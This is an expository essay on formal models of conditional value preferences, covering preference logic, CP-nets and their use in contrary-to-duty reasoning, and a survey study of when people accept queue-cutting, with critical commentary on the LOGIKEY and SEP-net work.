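# Conditional value preferences and their aggregation in formal logic

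## What a formal model of value preferences has to do

A conditional value preference is a statement that one value outweighs another when certain conditions hold. For example, "During an epidemic, public health comes before freedom of movement." Such statements are common in laws, court rulings and everyday moral discussion. Since the mid-twentieth century, logicians have looked for ways to write them precisely enough that a person, or now a computer, can work out what follows from them.

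Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Lomfeld (2024), in *Modelling Value-oriented Legal Reasoning in LOGIKEY*, give the epidemic as an example. They hold that a legal rule has a preference of this kind underneath it. A lockdown law, on their reading, rests on the following: if a pandemic occurs (E₁) and a voluntary shutdown fails (E₂), then health security outweighs the freedom to move. In symbols:

(E₁ ∧ E₂) → Freedom ≺ Health

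The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "if … then", and A ≺ B means that B is strictly better than A. If either condition fails, the formula implies nothing about the two values. We would need another rule to conclude that freedom comes first in ordinary years.

This work draws on several older literatures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) begins its history with Sören Halldén's *On the Logic of "Better"* (1957) and uses Georg Henrik von Wright's *The Logic of Preference* (1963) as its other reference point. Von Wright separated intrinsic preferences, which rest on liking alone, from extrinsic ones, which come with a reason. For example, one drinker may prefer claret to hock for the taste, and another because claret is better for her health. Value preferences are extrinsic because the value is the reason for the preference. Kenneth Arrow's *Social Choice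 and Individual Values* (1951) proved that no rule for combining many people's rankings into one can meet a small set of conditions that each look harmless. The practice of testing general rules against judgments about particular cases, and revising either, took its modern form from Nelson Goodman's work on logic (1955) and John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### Ranking outcomes

Before a logic can rank values, it has to rank something simpler. Most systems start with outcomes (also called worlds or states), each of which is one complete way things could turn out. If only two things matter in the epidemic, whether people may travel and whether the outbreak fades, there are four outcomes.

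| Outcome | Travel | Outbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| w₁ | free | fades |
| w₂ | banned | fades |
| w₃ | free | spreads |
| w₄ | banned | spreads |

A betterness ordering on this set is a relation ⪯, where w ⪯ v means that v is at least as good as w. It must be reflexive, so that every outcome is at least as good as itself, and transitive, so that w ⪯ v and v ⪯ u imply w ⪯ u. Strict betterness is defined from ⪯, with w ≺ v holding when w ⪯ v holds and v ⪯ w does not.

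Anyone who cares about both values and nothing else will rank w₁ highest and w₄ lowest. The difficulty is ranking the other two, a ban that works and free travel with a spreading disease. The ordering may rank w₂ above w₃, rank w₃ above w₂, or make them equally good. If it contains neither w₂ ⪯ w₃ nor w₃ ⪯ w₂, the two are incomparable. A total ordering rules out incomparability by requiring at least one of the two relations to hold for every pair.

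A small change to the example shows how being incomparable differs from being equally good. If the government compensated people for the days they lose to the ban, w₂ would become slightly better. By transitivity, the improved w₂ must be better than w₃ if the two were equally good before the change, whereas they may remain incomparable if they were incomparable before.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in a ranking by whether and how they could be filled. Some reflect a lack of knowledge or reflection, and more thought would fill them in exactly one way. Others could be filled in several ways, and nothing yet settles which. In the hardest cases, a person cannot compare the alternatives on a common basis. She may be unable to say, for example, whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.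 Economists commonly assume that a ranking is total, meaning that it has no gaps. This is useful because a single numerical scale can represent a ranking exactly only if the ranking is total and transitive. Benzmüller and colleagues do not assume totality. Leaving it out seems the safer default for values, but a theory with gaps will sometimes give no verdict when somebody has to decide.

Transitivity also has critics. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 because she likes its red ball more and the other balls equally. In the same way, she prefers box 2 to box 3 only for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 only for its blue ball, so her preferences form a cycle. The example depends on her indifference between balls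 also being intransitive. She prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2 but likes each as much as the one in box 3, presumably because she doesn't notice the smaller differences.

The best-known defence of transitivity is the money pump. If a stamp collector prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays ten cents for each swap she prefers, then starting from A, three swaps leave her with A again and thirty cents poorer. The argument works only if she can trade stamps against money and would always pay some sum, however small, for the next swap. Modellers have a simpler reason to want transitivity. Without it, preferring A to B and B to C does not imply preferring A to C, so very little follows from a set of preferences.

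### From outcomes to values

The ordering ranks the outcomes w₁ to w₄, but it does not yet rank freedom and health, because each value is true of several outcomes. Health is true of w₁ and w₂, and freedom is true of w₁ and w₃, so the two sets of outcomes overlap. The lockdown rule cannot mean that every outcome with health is better than every outcome with freedom, since w₁ is in both sets and cannot be better than itself.

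Ordinary speech has the same problem. Someone who says she prefers a dog to a cat may mean that she would rather have a dog and no cat than a cat and no dog. If she already owns a cat, she may mean that she would rather have both than the cat alone. Halldén and von Wright adopted the first reading as a general principle, on which A ≺ B holds exactly when "A without B" is worse than "B without A". In the epidemic example, this removes w₁ and w₄ from the comparison, so the preference depends only on whether w₃ ≺ w₂.

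The neat result depends on having only two features. A third feature, whether schools stay open, gives eight outcomes. Two have health without freedom and two have freedom without health, which makes four possible comparisons. Von Wright held everything else constant, so the preference for health compares outcomes only when schools are open in both or closed in both. It doesn't, for example, compare a ban with closed schools to free travel with open ones. Philosophers call this reading *ceteris paribus*, "other things being equal". It lets a man prefer red wine to white without preferring a poisoned red to a safe white, because those two glasses differ in more than colour.

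Other rules would require all four comparisons, or fewer. Logicians call the step from ranking outcomes to ranking sets of outcomes "lifting", and they have proposed several ways to do it, which lead to different conclusions from the same ordering.

### Two problems with one name

Many decisions involve more than two values. Benzmüller and colleagues imagine a legal case in which respect for property and economic benefit for society together outweigh legal certainty. This can be written as Certainty ≺ Property ⊕ Benefit, where ⊕ means "together with". This operation, value combination, joins several values on one side of a comparison, within a single point of view. In 2003, Trevor Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor raised the hard question here, which is whether several lesser values can jointly defeat a greater one.

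Four friends planning a holiday together each have their own ranking of the mountains, the coast and the city, and they need one ranking for the group. Combining their rankings is stakeholder aggregation. It starts from several complete points of view, and the result may be a ranking that none of the friends holds.

The literature uses "aggregation" both for combining different people's preferences and for combining different aspects of a choice. The shared term is mathematically justified because both problems can be represented as a list of orderings, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. In the holiday example, each ordering belongs to a person. In the design of a new building, each belongs to an aspect, such as cost, sustainability, aesthetics or fire safety. If no two orderings conflict, combining them is easy because X ranks above Y whenever at least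 one ordering puts it there. If some do conflict, people convert everything to a common unit such as money, treat the conflict as a tie, take a majority vote, weigh the matter by intuition, or revise one of the orderings.

The distinction matters for majority voting, which gives every ordering equal weight. That is reasonable when the orderings belong to four friends, but nobody would approve a building because it won on cost and looks and lost only on fire safety. The number of aspects, unlike the number of friends, also depends on how they are described. An architect who splits "looks" into façade and interior adds a vote.

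Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause showed in 1986 that no rule for merging one person's aspect-by-aspect rankings can meet four plausible conditions and always produce a total, transitive ranking. Arrow-style impossibility theorems therefore apply to one person's preferences as well as to a group's. But a condition that makes sense as fairness between people needs a different justification when it applies to aspects such as cost and fire safety.

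### What the software does

When there are only a few rules, a person can check by hand what follows from them. Von Wright's method for this breaks a preference down into comparisons between fully described cases. Suppose someone holds that, other things being equal, it is better for the outbreak to fade and worse for travel to stop. We can check whether it follows that a fading outbreak is better than a travel ban by using the principle about "A without B", which turns this into whether w₄ ≺ w₁. Her preference about the outbreak gives w₄ ≺ w₂ and her preference about travel gives w₂ ≺ w₁, so w₄ ≺ w₁ follows by transitivity.

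Benzmüller and colleagues use Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof is valid. HOL stands for higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties and relations as well as individual things, and so is expressive enough to contain other logics. A modeller defines outcomes, the betterness relation and the preference sign in HOL (an embedding), and can then use the existing tools to reason with these definitions. One such tool, Sledgehammer, passes a conjecture to several automatic provers and, if one succeeds, reports which axioms and lemmas the proof needed.

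A model finder instead searches for a countermodel, a concrete structure in which all the axioms hold and the conjecture fails. For example, the person who wants the outbreak to fade and travel to stay free need not accept Freedom ≺ Health. Everything she said holds in a structure of four outcomes with w₁ at the top, w₄ at the bottom, and neither w₂ nor w₃ ranked above the other, so w₃ ≺ w₂ is false there. Nitpick, the model finder in Isabelle/HOL, prints countermodels in full, and Benzmüller and colleagues often found them easy to read.

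Sometimes neither tool returns a result. The conjecture then remains undecided, because Nitpick searches only finite structures and an automatic prover can run out of time on a true conjecture.

### Consistent, provable, and right

These tools can answer two questions about a set of value preferences. The first is whether the axioms are consistent. A contradictory set is useless because in classical logic it implies every statement, including each verdict and its opposite. The model finder checks consistency by searching for a structure in which all the axioms are true.

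Conflicting rules can pass the consistency check if there are structures in which one of them never applies. For example, the lockdown rule is consistent with a new rule that Health ≺ Freedom if food supplies depend on people travelling, because food supplies do not depend on travel in some structures. But if the modeller adds the facts of a country where the lockdown conditions hold and food supplies do depend on travel, the axioms require both w₃ ≺ w₂ and w₂ ≺ w₃, which the definition of strict betterness forbids. The modeller therefore has to repeat the check with the facts of each case included.

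The tools can also check whether a given verdict follows from the axioms. A machine-checked proof settles this about as firmly as anything can. Anyone who accepts the axioms is then committed to the verdict, but the proof is no evidence that anyone should accept the axioms.

Logic can't settle whether the verdicts match what people judge, which is an empirical question. Benzmüller and colleagues addressed it by asking Lomfeld, a lawyer and legal philosopher, to check Nitpick's structures for anything implausible. Since the team was encoding Lomfeld's own theory, this was a good way to find out whether the encoding captures the theory, but a weak test of the theory itself. Researchers can use surveys and experiments to put the same question to people with no stake in the answer.

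### When the verdict and the judgement disagree

If the axioms imply a verdict that nearly everyone rejects, the axioms and the popular judgement cannot both be right, but logic alone does not determine which to revise. One method of deciding, usually called reflective equilibrium, is to move between general principles and judgements about cases, adjusting either until the two agree. Goodman proposed it for rules of inference, and Rawls brought it into moral philosophy.

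The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that Rawls admitted only considered judgements to the process. These come from people who are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and have nothing to gain from the answer. In the narrow form of the method, the reasoner fits principles to her initial judgements and makes only small repairs. In the wide form, which Rawls favoured, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, any of which may overturn an initial judgement.

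Benzmüller and colleagues borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" for the end point of their own cycle of encoding, testing and revising. The comparison is apt, but if a team adjusts its axioms until they produce the expected rulings, the cases used to adjust them cannot also count as independent support. The philosopher Norman Daniels similarly required that, in wide reflective equilibrium, a background theory adds support to a principle only if it does not rest on the same judgements that the principle was meant to fit.

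Reflective equilibrium faces deeper objections. Richard Brandt argued that a person's confidence in her starting judgements is no reason to think them credible, so the result may be a coherent fiction. Two careful people may also reach different equilibria, and Rawls conceded that even one person may have no unique equilibrium. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and that expertise did not reduce the effect. Defenders reply that the wide form can take such findings into account and correct for them. Critics answer that a method that can accommodate every objection gives little guidance. Part of the difficulty may be that the method has mostly remained informal. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) offer a formal model of it in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* and note that almost nobody had tried before.

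Most of this literature describes one philosopher adjusting her own views. Public versions use other people's views, collected through surveys or interviews. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the method describes a variant that takes only the public's verdicts on particular cases and leaves the theorising to the philosopher, on the grounds that untrained respondents may hold no general principles, or conflicting ones. Verdicts from such respondents are less likely to be shaped by the theory being tested. But the adjustment is then mostly one-way, because a researcher can change her axioms in response to a survey but cannot change the respondents' judgements.

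## Conditional preference networks and judgements about jumping a queue

Ranking every outcome by hand soon becomes impractical, since just ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 outcomes. But most people can answer small questions, such as whether they would rather have red or white wine if the main course is fish. A conditional preference network, or CP-net, builds a ranking of whole outcomes from answers like these. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2011), which first appeared in 2004, gave the model its standard definition.

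### Variables, parents and tables

A CP-net starts from a list of variables, each with a finite set of settings. (The literature calls these "values", which would be confusing here.) An outcome gives every variable one setting. For each variable, the person names its parents, which are the other variables that can change her preference about it. She fills in a table with one row for every combination of the parents' settings, and in each row she ranks the variable's own settings. Drawing an arrow to each variable from each of its parents produces the network.

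Ten yes-or-no variables with at most one parent each need no more than nineteen rows if the arrows form no loops. Boutilier and colleagues prove that at least one ranking of the outcomes satisfies every table in a loop-free net. With loops, the tables may contradict each other.

Each row holds *ceteris paribus*, in von Wright's sense. A row that ranks red wine above white when the main course is meat therefore does not by itself rank two meat dinners that differ in both soup and wine.

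Suppose a doctor thinks it better, other things being equal, that her patient consents to treatment. Treating him is better if he consents, and not treating him is better if he doesn't. Consent is then the parent of treatment in the network.

| Variable | Condition | Preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | none | no consent ≺ consent |
| Treatment | consent | no treatment ≺ treatment |
| Treatment | no consent | treatment ≺ no treatment |

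There are four outcomes. The rows for treatment compare outcomes with the same consent, so they give "consent only ≺ consent and treatment" and "treatment only ≺ neither". The row for consent compares outcomes with the same treatment, so it gives "neither ≺ consent only". These three comparisons join into a chain:

treatment only ≺ neither ≺ consent only ≺ consent and treatment

The three rows therefore determine a total ordering. Boutilier and colleagues get the same result from an example with soup and wine, and find it somewhat surprising that so little information is enough.

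Each step up the chain is an improving flip, which changes one variable to a setting that its table ranks higher and keeps everything else fixed. A sequence of improving flips proves that its last outcome is better than its first. In a loop-free net, if no such sequence leads from one outcome to another, then some ranking satisfies all the tables without ranking the second outcome above the first.

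Most nets don't rank every pair of outcomes. Suppose the doctor also thinks it better to explain her decisions, whatever else happens. This third variable has no parents and no children. Treating a consenting patient without explaining why is then incomparable with treating an unwilling patient and explaining why. Moving from the first case to the second would require a flip from consent to no consent, moving back would require a flip from explaining to not explaining, and neither flip is ever an improvement. Nearly everyone would say that forcing treatment on someone is worse than failing to explain it, but the doctor's tables don't imply this.

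The eight outcomes now form 28 pairs, six of which are incomparable. Fourteen total orderings satisfy the tables, and one of them ranks every outcome with an explanation above every outcome without one.

### A priority that nobody stated

Among the original four outcomes, "consent only" violates the doctor's preference about treatment, because a consenting patient goes untreated. "Neither" violates her preference about consent but satisfies the one about treatment. Since neither ≺ consent only, violating the parent preference is worse than violating the child preference, although the doctor never said so.

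The priority comes from the *ceteris paribus* reading, under which the preference for consent applies to untreated patients as well as treated ones. Changing an untreated patient's refusal into consent therefore counts as an improvement, even though the doctor was right not to treat the patient who refused and should have treated the patient who consented.

This result is questionable, because a patient who refuses and goes untreated has got what he chose, while a patient who consents and goes untreated has not. Someone who cares only that treatment matches consent might try to express this by being indifferent about consent itself. Boutilier and colleagues show that tables of this form contradict each other. Indifference makes "consent only" exactly as good as "neither", and "treatment only" exactly as good as "consent and treatment". But the rows for treatment put "consent and treatment"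 above "consent only", and "neither" above "treatment only", so "consent and treatment" comes out better than itself. Boutilier and colleagues suggest either a network with a loop, in which each variable is a parent of the other, or merging the two variables into one with four settings. Merging works, but the person then has to rank the four combinations directly, which a CP-net was supposed to make unnecessary.

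An arrow in a CP-net thus records that one preference depends on another variable and also makes that variable more important. A modeller cannot express the dependence without also imposing the priority.

The priority does not always settle a comparison. Suppose a follow-up appointment is better for treated patients and pointless for untreated ones, so that treatment is the parent of the appointment. One patient refuses, goes untreated and gets no appointment, which violates only the preference about consent. Another consents, goes untreated and gets a pointless appointment, which violates both lower preferences, those about treatment and the appointment. Boutilier and colleagues show that two such outcomes are incomparable. The network therefore does not determine whether several lesser values can jointly defeat a greater one, which is the question Bench-Capon and Sartor raise.

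### Finding the best outcome and comparing two others

A program can find the best outcome in time proportional to the number of variables. It starts with the variables that have no parents and follows the arrows down, giving each variable the best setting in the relevant row of its table. The same method works when some facts are fixed. If the patient refuses, the program fixes "no consent" and arrives at "no treatment" and "explain".

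Boutilier and colleagues describe software that displays medical records according to a physician's recorded preferences about how scans, graphs and notes should appear together. When a reader enlarges one scan, the software treats that choice as fixed and rearranges the rest.

Comparing two arbitrary outcomes can be much harder, because the program has to find a sequence of improving flips or establish that none exists. A sequence may need to flip the same variable several times. If every variable has two settings and at most one parent, the time grows with the square of the number of variables. For more complex networks the problem is NP-complete, even when at most one directed path joins any two variables, so every known method takes time that, in the worst case, grows faster than any fixed power of the number of variables. Boutilier and colleagues left open exactly how hard the problem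 is for loop-free networks in general.

Someone presenting a list of options often needs only an order that never contradicts the tables, and a program can produce one quickly. No option in the list is provably better than one above it, though neighbours may be incomparable.

Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017), in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, considered CP-nets a promising way to represent ethical theories that rank options without measuring them. People can state their preferences without numbers, and a verdict can depend on context. But a machine facing two catastrophic options might have very little time to compare them. This is unlikely to be a serious obstacle with only a handful of variables, since a computer can check all the outcomes. The limits on what the tables can express seem a bigger problem for moral uses.

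### What a CP-net cannot express

Loreggia and colleagues note that some orderings have no CP-net. The lockdown example has one such ordering. Suppose someone always prefers free travel to a ban, always prefers a fading outbreak to a spreading one, and puts health first when the two conflict. Her ordering is w₄ ≺ w₃ ≺ w₂ ≺ w₁, where w₂ is a ban that works and w₃ is free travel with a spreading disease. Both of her preferences are unconditional, so her net has no arrows. In that net, w₂ and w₃ are incomparable because they differ in two variables, and each row of a preference table compares settings of only one.

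An arrow from the outbreak to travel would produce w₃ ≺ w₂, but only if her preference about travel reversed when the disease spread. The full ordering would then be w₃ ≺ w₄ ≺ w₂ ≺ w₁. This would put health first, but it would also require her to prefer a failed travel ban to free travel while the disease spreads. A CP-net expresses conditional preferences about one feature at a time, so it cannot directly state that health outweighs freedom. A priority between features appears only as a side effect of these conditional preferences.

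Conditional preference networks also do not represent degrees. A variable may have many settings, such as delays of one, ten and sixty minutes, but its table only ranks them. Another table can list a ten-minute delay as acceptable for an ill person and unacceptable for a hungry one, but it cannot derive this from how ill the person is and how long the others would wait. For theories that measure costs and benefits, Loreggia and colleagues point to soft constraints, which attach a number or other grade to each combination of settings. Soft constraints can represent any partial ordering, but somebody has to supply the grades.

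Loreggia and colleagues also proposed treating a moral code as a reference CP-net and measuring how far an individual's net is from it. They acknowledge that a small change to a table can alter many comparisons. In the doctor's original net, reversing the preference about consent reverses four of the six comparisons between outcomes. Reversing only her preference about treating consenting patients reverses one comparison and leaves another undecided. A sensible measure would have to assign very different distances to these two changes, although each alters a single row.

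### Duties that arise when another duty is broken

The priority of parents over children is useful in ethics and law, where many rules say what to do after someone has broken another rule. For example, a supplier must deliver on time, and if she delivers late, she must pay a penalty. Logicians call the second rule a contrary-to-duty obligation.

In *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets*, Calegari, Loreggia and colleagues (2020) use the example of a seaside town that forbids dogs. A house with no dog must not have a fence, but a house that has a dog anyway must have one. Any fence must be white.

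Standard deontic logic, the basic logic of obligation, cannot express these rules together. It divides worlds into ideal and non-ideal ones, and something is obligatory if it is true in every ideal world. No ideal world contains a dog, so none contains a fence, and therefore nobody can have a duty to build one. The town needs a ranking in which a fenced dog is better than an unfenced dog but worse than no dog.

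A CP-net with dogs as the parent of fences gives exactly that:

dog without fence ≺ dog with fence ≺ fence only ≺ neither

This is the doctor's net with different labels. Here, violating the main duty does seem worse than violating the duty that depends on it. The net would still be wrong for a town that objected more to a fence without a dog than to a dog behind a fence.

Calegari and colleagues also use the net to distinguish two kinds of permission. The town has a rule that people may have a cat or not. It has no rule about bobcats, and one resident wants to keep one. In the model, having a cat and not having one are equally good, other things being equal, while outcomes with a bobcat are incomparable to outcomes without one. Standard deontic logic treats both animals as permitted in the same sense because it cannot distinguish an explicit permission from a gap in the rules.

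Conditional preference networks also let us distinguish two sources of incomparability. The doctor who explains herself has a preference about every variable but none about certain combinations, and adding an arrow could fill such a gap. The town has no preference about bobcats at all, so no sequence of flips in either direction connects the outcomes with a bobcat to those without, and only a new rule could connect them.

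### Asking people about queues

These examples show what a CP-net can represent, but they are not evidence that people's moral judgements have this form. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected such evidence for the everyday rule against cutting into a queue in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*. They present the work as a study of what people think is right and make no claim about what is right.

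Awad and colleagues base their hypothesis on "dual process" theories of moral judgement, which separate fast thinking that applies a rule from slow thinking that weighs a case. On the usual view, slow thinking adds up benefits and harms. The researchers propose that it also includes universalization, which means asking what would happen if everyone felt free to act the same way. They expected people to use both forms of slow thinking to decide when to override the rule.

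The researchers recruited 407 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about one queue, at a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). In each scenario, someone had a different reason for wanting to skip the queue, and respondents answered yes or no when asked whether skipping it was acceptable.

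Respondents also estimated how much better or worse off the cutting would make the person cutting in, the first, middle and last person in the queue, and everyone in the queue combined. They also judged how things would go if everyone in that situation did the same. They gave these answers on a scale from −50 to +50. Finally, they rated how likely the situation was to arise on a given day, from 0 to 100.

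The following table shows acceptance in 12 of the 25 scenarios. The shares are calculated from averages in the preprint's appendix, which match its chart only if they record the proportion who said no. "Main service" means the person wants what the queue is for, such as buying something at the deli.

| Queue | Reason for cutting in | Main service? | Said yes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deli | diabetic who urgently needs sugar | yes | 89% |
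| Deli | dropped a spoon | no | 85% |
| Deli | refill of tap water | no | 56% |
| Deli | questions about a catering order | no | 31% |
| Deli | another soda | yes | 31% |
| Deli | wants a sandwich | yes | 21% |
| Bathroom | about to vomit | yes | 86% |
| Bathroom | only needs to wash hands | no | 46% |
| Bathroom | needs to use the bathroom | yes | 25% |
| Airport | flight leaves in 20 minutes | yes | 59% |
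| Airport | works at an airport café | no | 45% |
| Airport | flight leaves in 3 hours | yes | 19% |

The appendix figures fit a total of 400 respondents, so they probably include people whom the main analysis left out.

A simple exception, such as "you may cut in if you don't want the main service", clearly fails. The diabetic wants to buy something and nearly everyone lets him through, while most people refuse the customer with the catering questions. Awad and colleagues also argue that the gradual decline from 89% to 19% counts against any all-or-nothing rule. That inference is weaker because each respondent gave a plain yes or no, so a figure of 56% could come from two groups with different firm rules. The percentages measure disagreement between people, not whether anyone's own standard is a matter of degree.

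### What predicted acceptance

The worse respondents expected the effects to be, on every estimate of harm, the less often they accepted cutting in. Answers to the universalization question correlated most strongly with the verdict. More detailed tests split each estimate into four bands and compared the verdicts between bands. In these tests, the benefit to the person cutting in had no clear influence. Respondents seem to have thought about the harm to others and mostly ignored how much the person gained. This is slightly odd given how readily they made way for the diabetic. However, the tests compared respondents within a scenario, and everyone judging the diabetic knew that he needed sugar, so his gain may have affected their verdicts through his reason for cutting in.

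The correlations do not establish whether respondents estimated the harm and then decided, or decided that cutting in was wrong and then rated its effects accordingly. To learn more, Awad and colleagues asked half the sample for the estimates first and the other half for the verdicts first. The order made no significant difference in any of the 25 scenarios, and they conjecture that people had already weighed the effects before giving a verdict. The result fits equally well with people having already reached a verdict before estimating the effects. The test could also have missed moderate effects, since each half of a location's sample had only about 65 people. Acceptance of the catering questions was 24% in one half and 38% in the other, and even this gap fell short of the usual threshold for significance.

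Location seemed to matter too. Verdicts for the airport differed strongly from those for the deli and the bathroom, and Awad and colleagues take this as a sign that people sometimes judge from the setting alone. But the airport scenarios also had different reasons for cutting in, and the analysis pooled four reasons from each location, so the difference may come from the reasons. The preprint also describes its statistical test as one for paired samples, although each respondent saw only one location, so the exact p-values for these comparisons deserve little weight.

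### Adding the situation to the network

An ordinary CP-net has no natural place for most of this information. Nobody in a queue chooses whether the queue is at a deli or an airport, so a table ranking the locations would be pointless. A respondent's estimate of harm is a number she uses to reach a verdict, not something she has a preference about.

Awad and colleagues therefore defined the SEP-net, short for scenarios, evaluations and preferences. Scenario variables describe the situation, such as the location and the reason for cutting in, and have neither parents nor preference tables. Evaluation variables hold numbers, such as the expected harm to the last person in the queue, and a function supplies one estimate for each. Preference variables work as in a CP-net, except that their parents can be of any of the three types. Two outcomes are comparable only if they have the same scenario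 and their evaluation variables match the estimates. A SEP-net with only preference variables is an ordinary CP-net.

The team interprets an arrow straight from the scenario to the verdict as fast thinking, and a route through the estimates as slow thinking. They give the example of a man who never lets anyone cut in at an airport, for security reasons. Elsewhere he lets people in unless he is running late himself.

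The extension also avoids giving unwanted priority to parent variables. It includes no preference between being at a deli and at an airport, so no preference about location can be violated.

But the queue study has only one preference variable, with the settings yes and no. For each scenario and set of estimates, the ordering therefore contains two items, and the net only chooses between them. Sequences of flips, incomparable combinations and the computational difficulty of comparing outcomes do not arise. The study tests whether the situation and its estimated effects help to predict a verdict, but not whether people's moral preferences combine as a CP-net implies. Testing that would require questions about at least two features that people care about, such as consent and treatment.

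### How well the extended network predicts

*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2025), a short summary of the team's 2024 journal article, describes the prediction test. The task was to predict whether an individual would let someone cut in, given the location, the reason and the estimates. The simpler of two SEP-nets, SEP-Table, sorted the estimates into four bands and used the most common answer in the training data in its preference table. The team compared SEP-Table with standard machine-learning methods using five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the other four.

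SEP-Table and XGBoost, a widely used method that combines many decision trees, each predicted 78.7% of the answers correctly. The second SEP-net reached 78.3%, a random forest 76.5%, a group of neural networks 71.7% and a support vector machine 71.2%. The abstract's claim that the model outperforms standard methods is therefore true of all of them except XGBoost, which it equalled. SEP-Table trained faster than XGBoost, in 22 milliseconds against 109, though the difference hardly matters at this scale. Its more important advantage is that a person can read the table and see why it gives a verdict.

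On the appendix figures, a baseline that guesses the more popular answer in each scenario for every respondent would be right about 72% of the time. The support vector machine and the neural networks did no better than this baseline, and the best models beat it by about seven percentage points. So respondents' own estimates probably help somewhat in predicting their verdicts, but most of the accuracy comes from knowing which scenario they were judging.

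Filling the table with the most common answer also combines people's judgements by majority vote. Researchers in social choice have studied ways to combine several people's CP-nets, but here the answers are pooled without first building a net for each person. The resulting table may not match any one respondent's judgements.

The hardest test would use scenarios the model has never seen. Awad and colleagues begin with the human ability to judge new cases, which they want machines to acquire. Ordinary cross-validation does not measure this ability, because answers about the same scenario, such as the dropped spoon, can appear in both the training and the test data. The summary mentions no test that held out whole scenarios. The team has published all the data from the journal article, *When is it acceptable to break the rules?* (2024), on GitHub, so other researchers could train a model on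 24 scenarios and test it on the 25th.

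## A modal logic of preference with an operator for combining values

Benzmüller and colleagues wanted a language that, unlike a CP-net, can state directly that one value or group of values outweighs another. They added the operator ⊕ to a logic that Johan van Benthem, Patrick Girard and Olivier Roy published in 2009.

### Looking up the ordering

Modal logic, originally the logic of necessity and possibility, evaluates sentences as true or false at outcomes, called worlds. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true, and an A-world is a world where A is true. The betterness relation ⪯ is reflexive and transitive, as before, and some worlds may be incomparable. The logic has three basic operators.

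| Formula | True at world w when |
| --- | --- |
| ◇⪯ A | A is true at some world at least as good as w |
| ◇≺ A | A is true at some world strictly better than w |
| E A | A is true at some world, wherever it ranks |

Replacing "some" with "every" gives □⪯ A, □≺ A and U A. In the epidemic example, ◇≺ Health is true at w₃, where people travel freely and the disease spreads, because Health is true at w₁, which is better than w₃. Laws also connect the operators. For instance, ◇≺◇⪯ A implies ◇≺ A, because any world at least as good as a better world is also better.

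Benzmüller and colleagues suggest reading □≺ A as "A is recommended", since A is then true at every better world. This reading fails at a best world such as w₁. No world is better than w₁, so everything is recommended there, including contradictions. They mention that a modeller can rule this out by requiring every world to have a strictly better one. But no finite set of worlds can meet that requirement, because a sequence of ever better worlds would eventually have to return to an earlier one. A modeller who adopts it can therefore no longer rely on Nitpick, which searches only finite structures.

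### Four ways to compare sets of worlds

To compare values, the logic needs a lifting from worlds to sets of worlds. Each side of the comparison can take the quantifier "some" (E) or "every" (A), which gives four liftings.

| Lifting | A ≺ B holds when |
| --- | --- |
| EE | some A-world is worse than some B-world |
| AE | every A-world is worse than some B-world, which may differ from case to case |
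| EA | one and the same B-world is better than every A-world |
| AA | every A-world is worse than every B-world |

Each also has a weak form, A ⪯ B, which replaces "better" with "at least as good", so there are eight relations in all.

Suppose a traveller can go to the sea or the mountains, by coach or by train. The following table shows whether "coach ≺ train" holds for four travellers with different rankings.

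| Ranking of the four trips | EE | AE | EA | AA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| coach to sea ≺ coach to mountains ≺ train to sea ≺ train to mountains | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| train to sea ≺ coach to sea ≺ coach to mountains ≺ train to mountains | yes | yes | yes | no |
| coach to sea ≺ train to sea; coach to mountains ≺ train to mountains; no other comparisons | yes | yes | no | no |
| coach to sea ≺ train to sea ≺ train to mountains ≺ coach to mountains | yes | no | no | no |

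In the third row, the traveller cannot compare the sea with the mountains. AE and EA differ only in cases like this one, at least when the number of worlds is finite. If the ordering is total, there is a best coach trip, and any train trip better than that one is also better than the others.

The operators can express AE and EE exactly. Under AE, A ≺ B becomes U(A → ◇≺ B), which means that wherever A is true, B is true somewhere better. Under EE, it becomes E(A ∧ ◇≺ B). The operators cannot express EA and AA exactly, because from any world they reach only worlds that are at least as good. The nearest formula to EA is E(B ∧ □⪯ ¬A), where ¬ means "not". It requires a B-world with no A-world at its level or above. In a total ordering, all the A-worlds must then be below it, but otherwise some may be incomparable. For the undecided traveller, the formula is true because no coach trip is at least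 as good as the train to the sea, but EA is false because no train trip beats both coach trips. Isabelle's automatic provers confirmed that the formulas for EE and AE match the definitions in every model, and that those for EA and AA match if the ordering is total.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preference logic, van Benthem, Girard and Roy identify von Wright's notion of preference with AA restricted to worlds that agree on everything else. Benzmüller and colleagues also encoded such *ceteris paribus* versions, but their legal examples use the unrestricted relations.

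### A value as a set of worlds

Lomfeld's theory of legal values has four basic values, with freedom opposed to security and utility opposed to equality. Eight more specific principles lie between these values. The encoding treats each principle as a set of two basic values.

| Basic values | Principles |
| --- | --- |
| freedom, utility | individual choice; economic gain |
| freedom, equality | responsibility; fairness |
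| security, utility | stability; efficiency |
| security, equality | reliance; equity |

The encoding represents eight principles with four sets, so it cannot distinguish stability from efficiency. Benzmüller and colleagues acknowledge this simplification and suggest adding a third axis to fix it.

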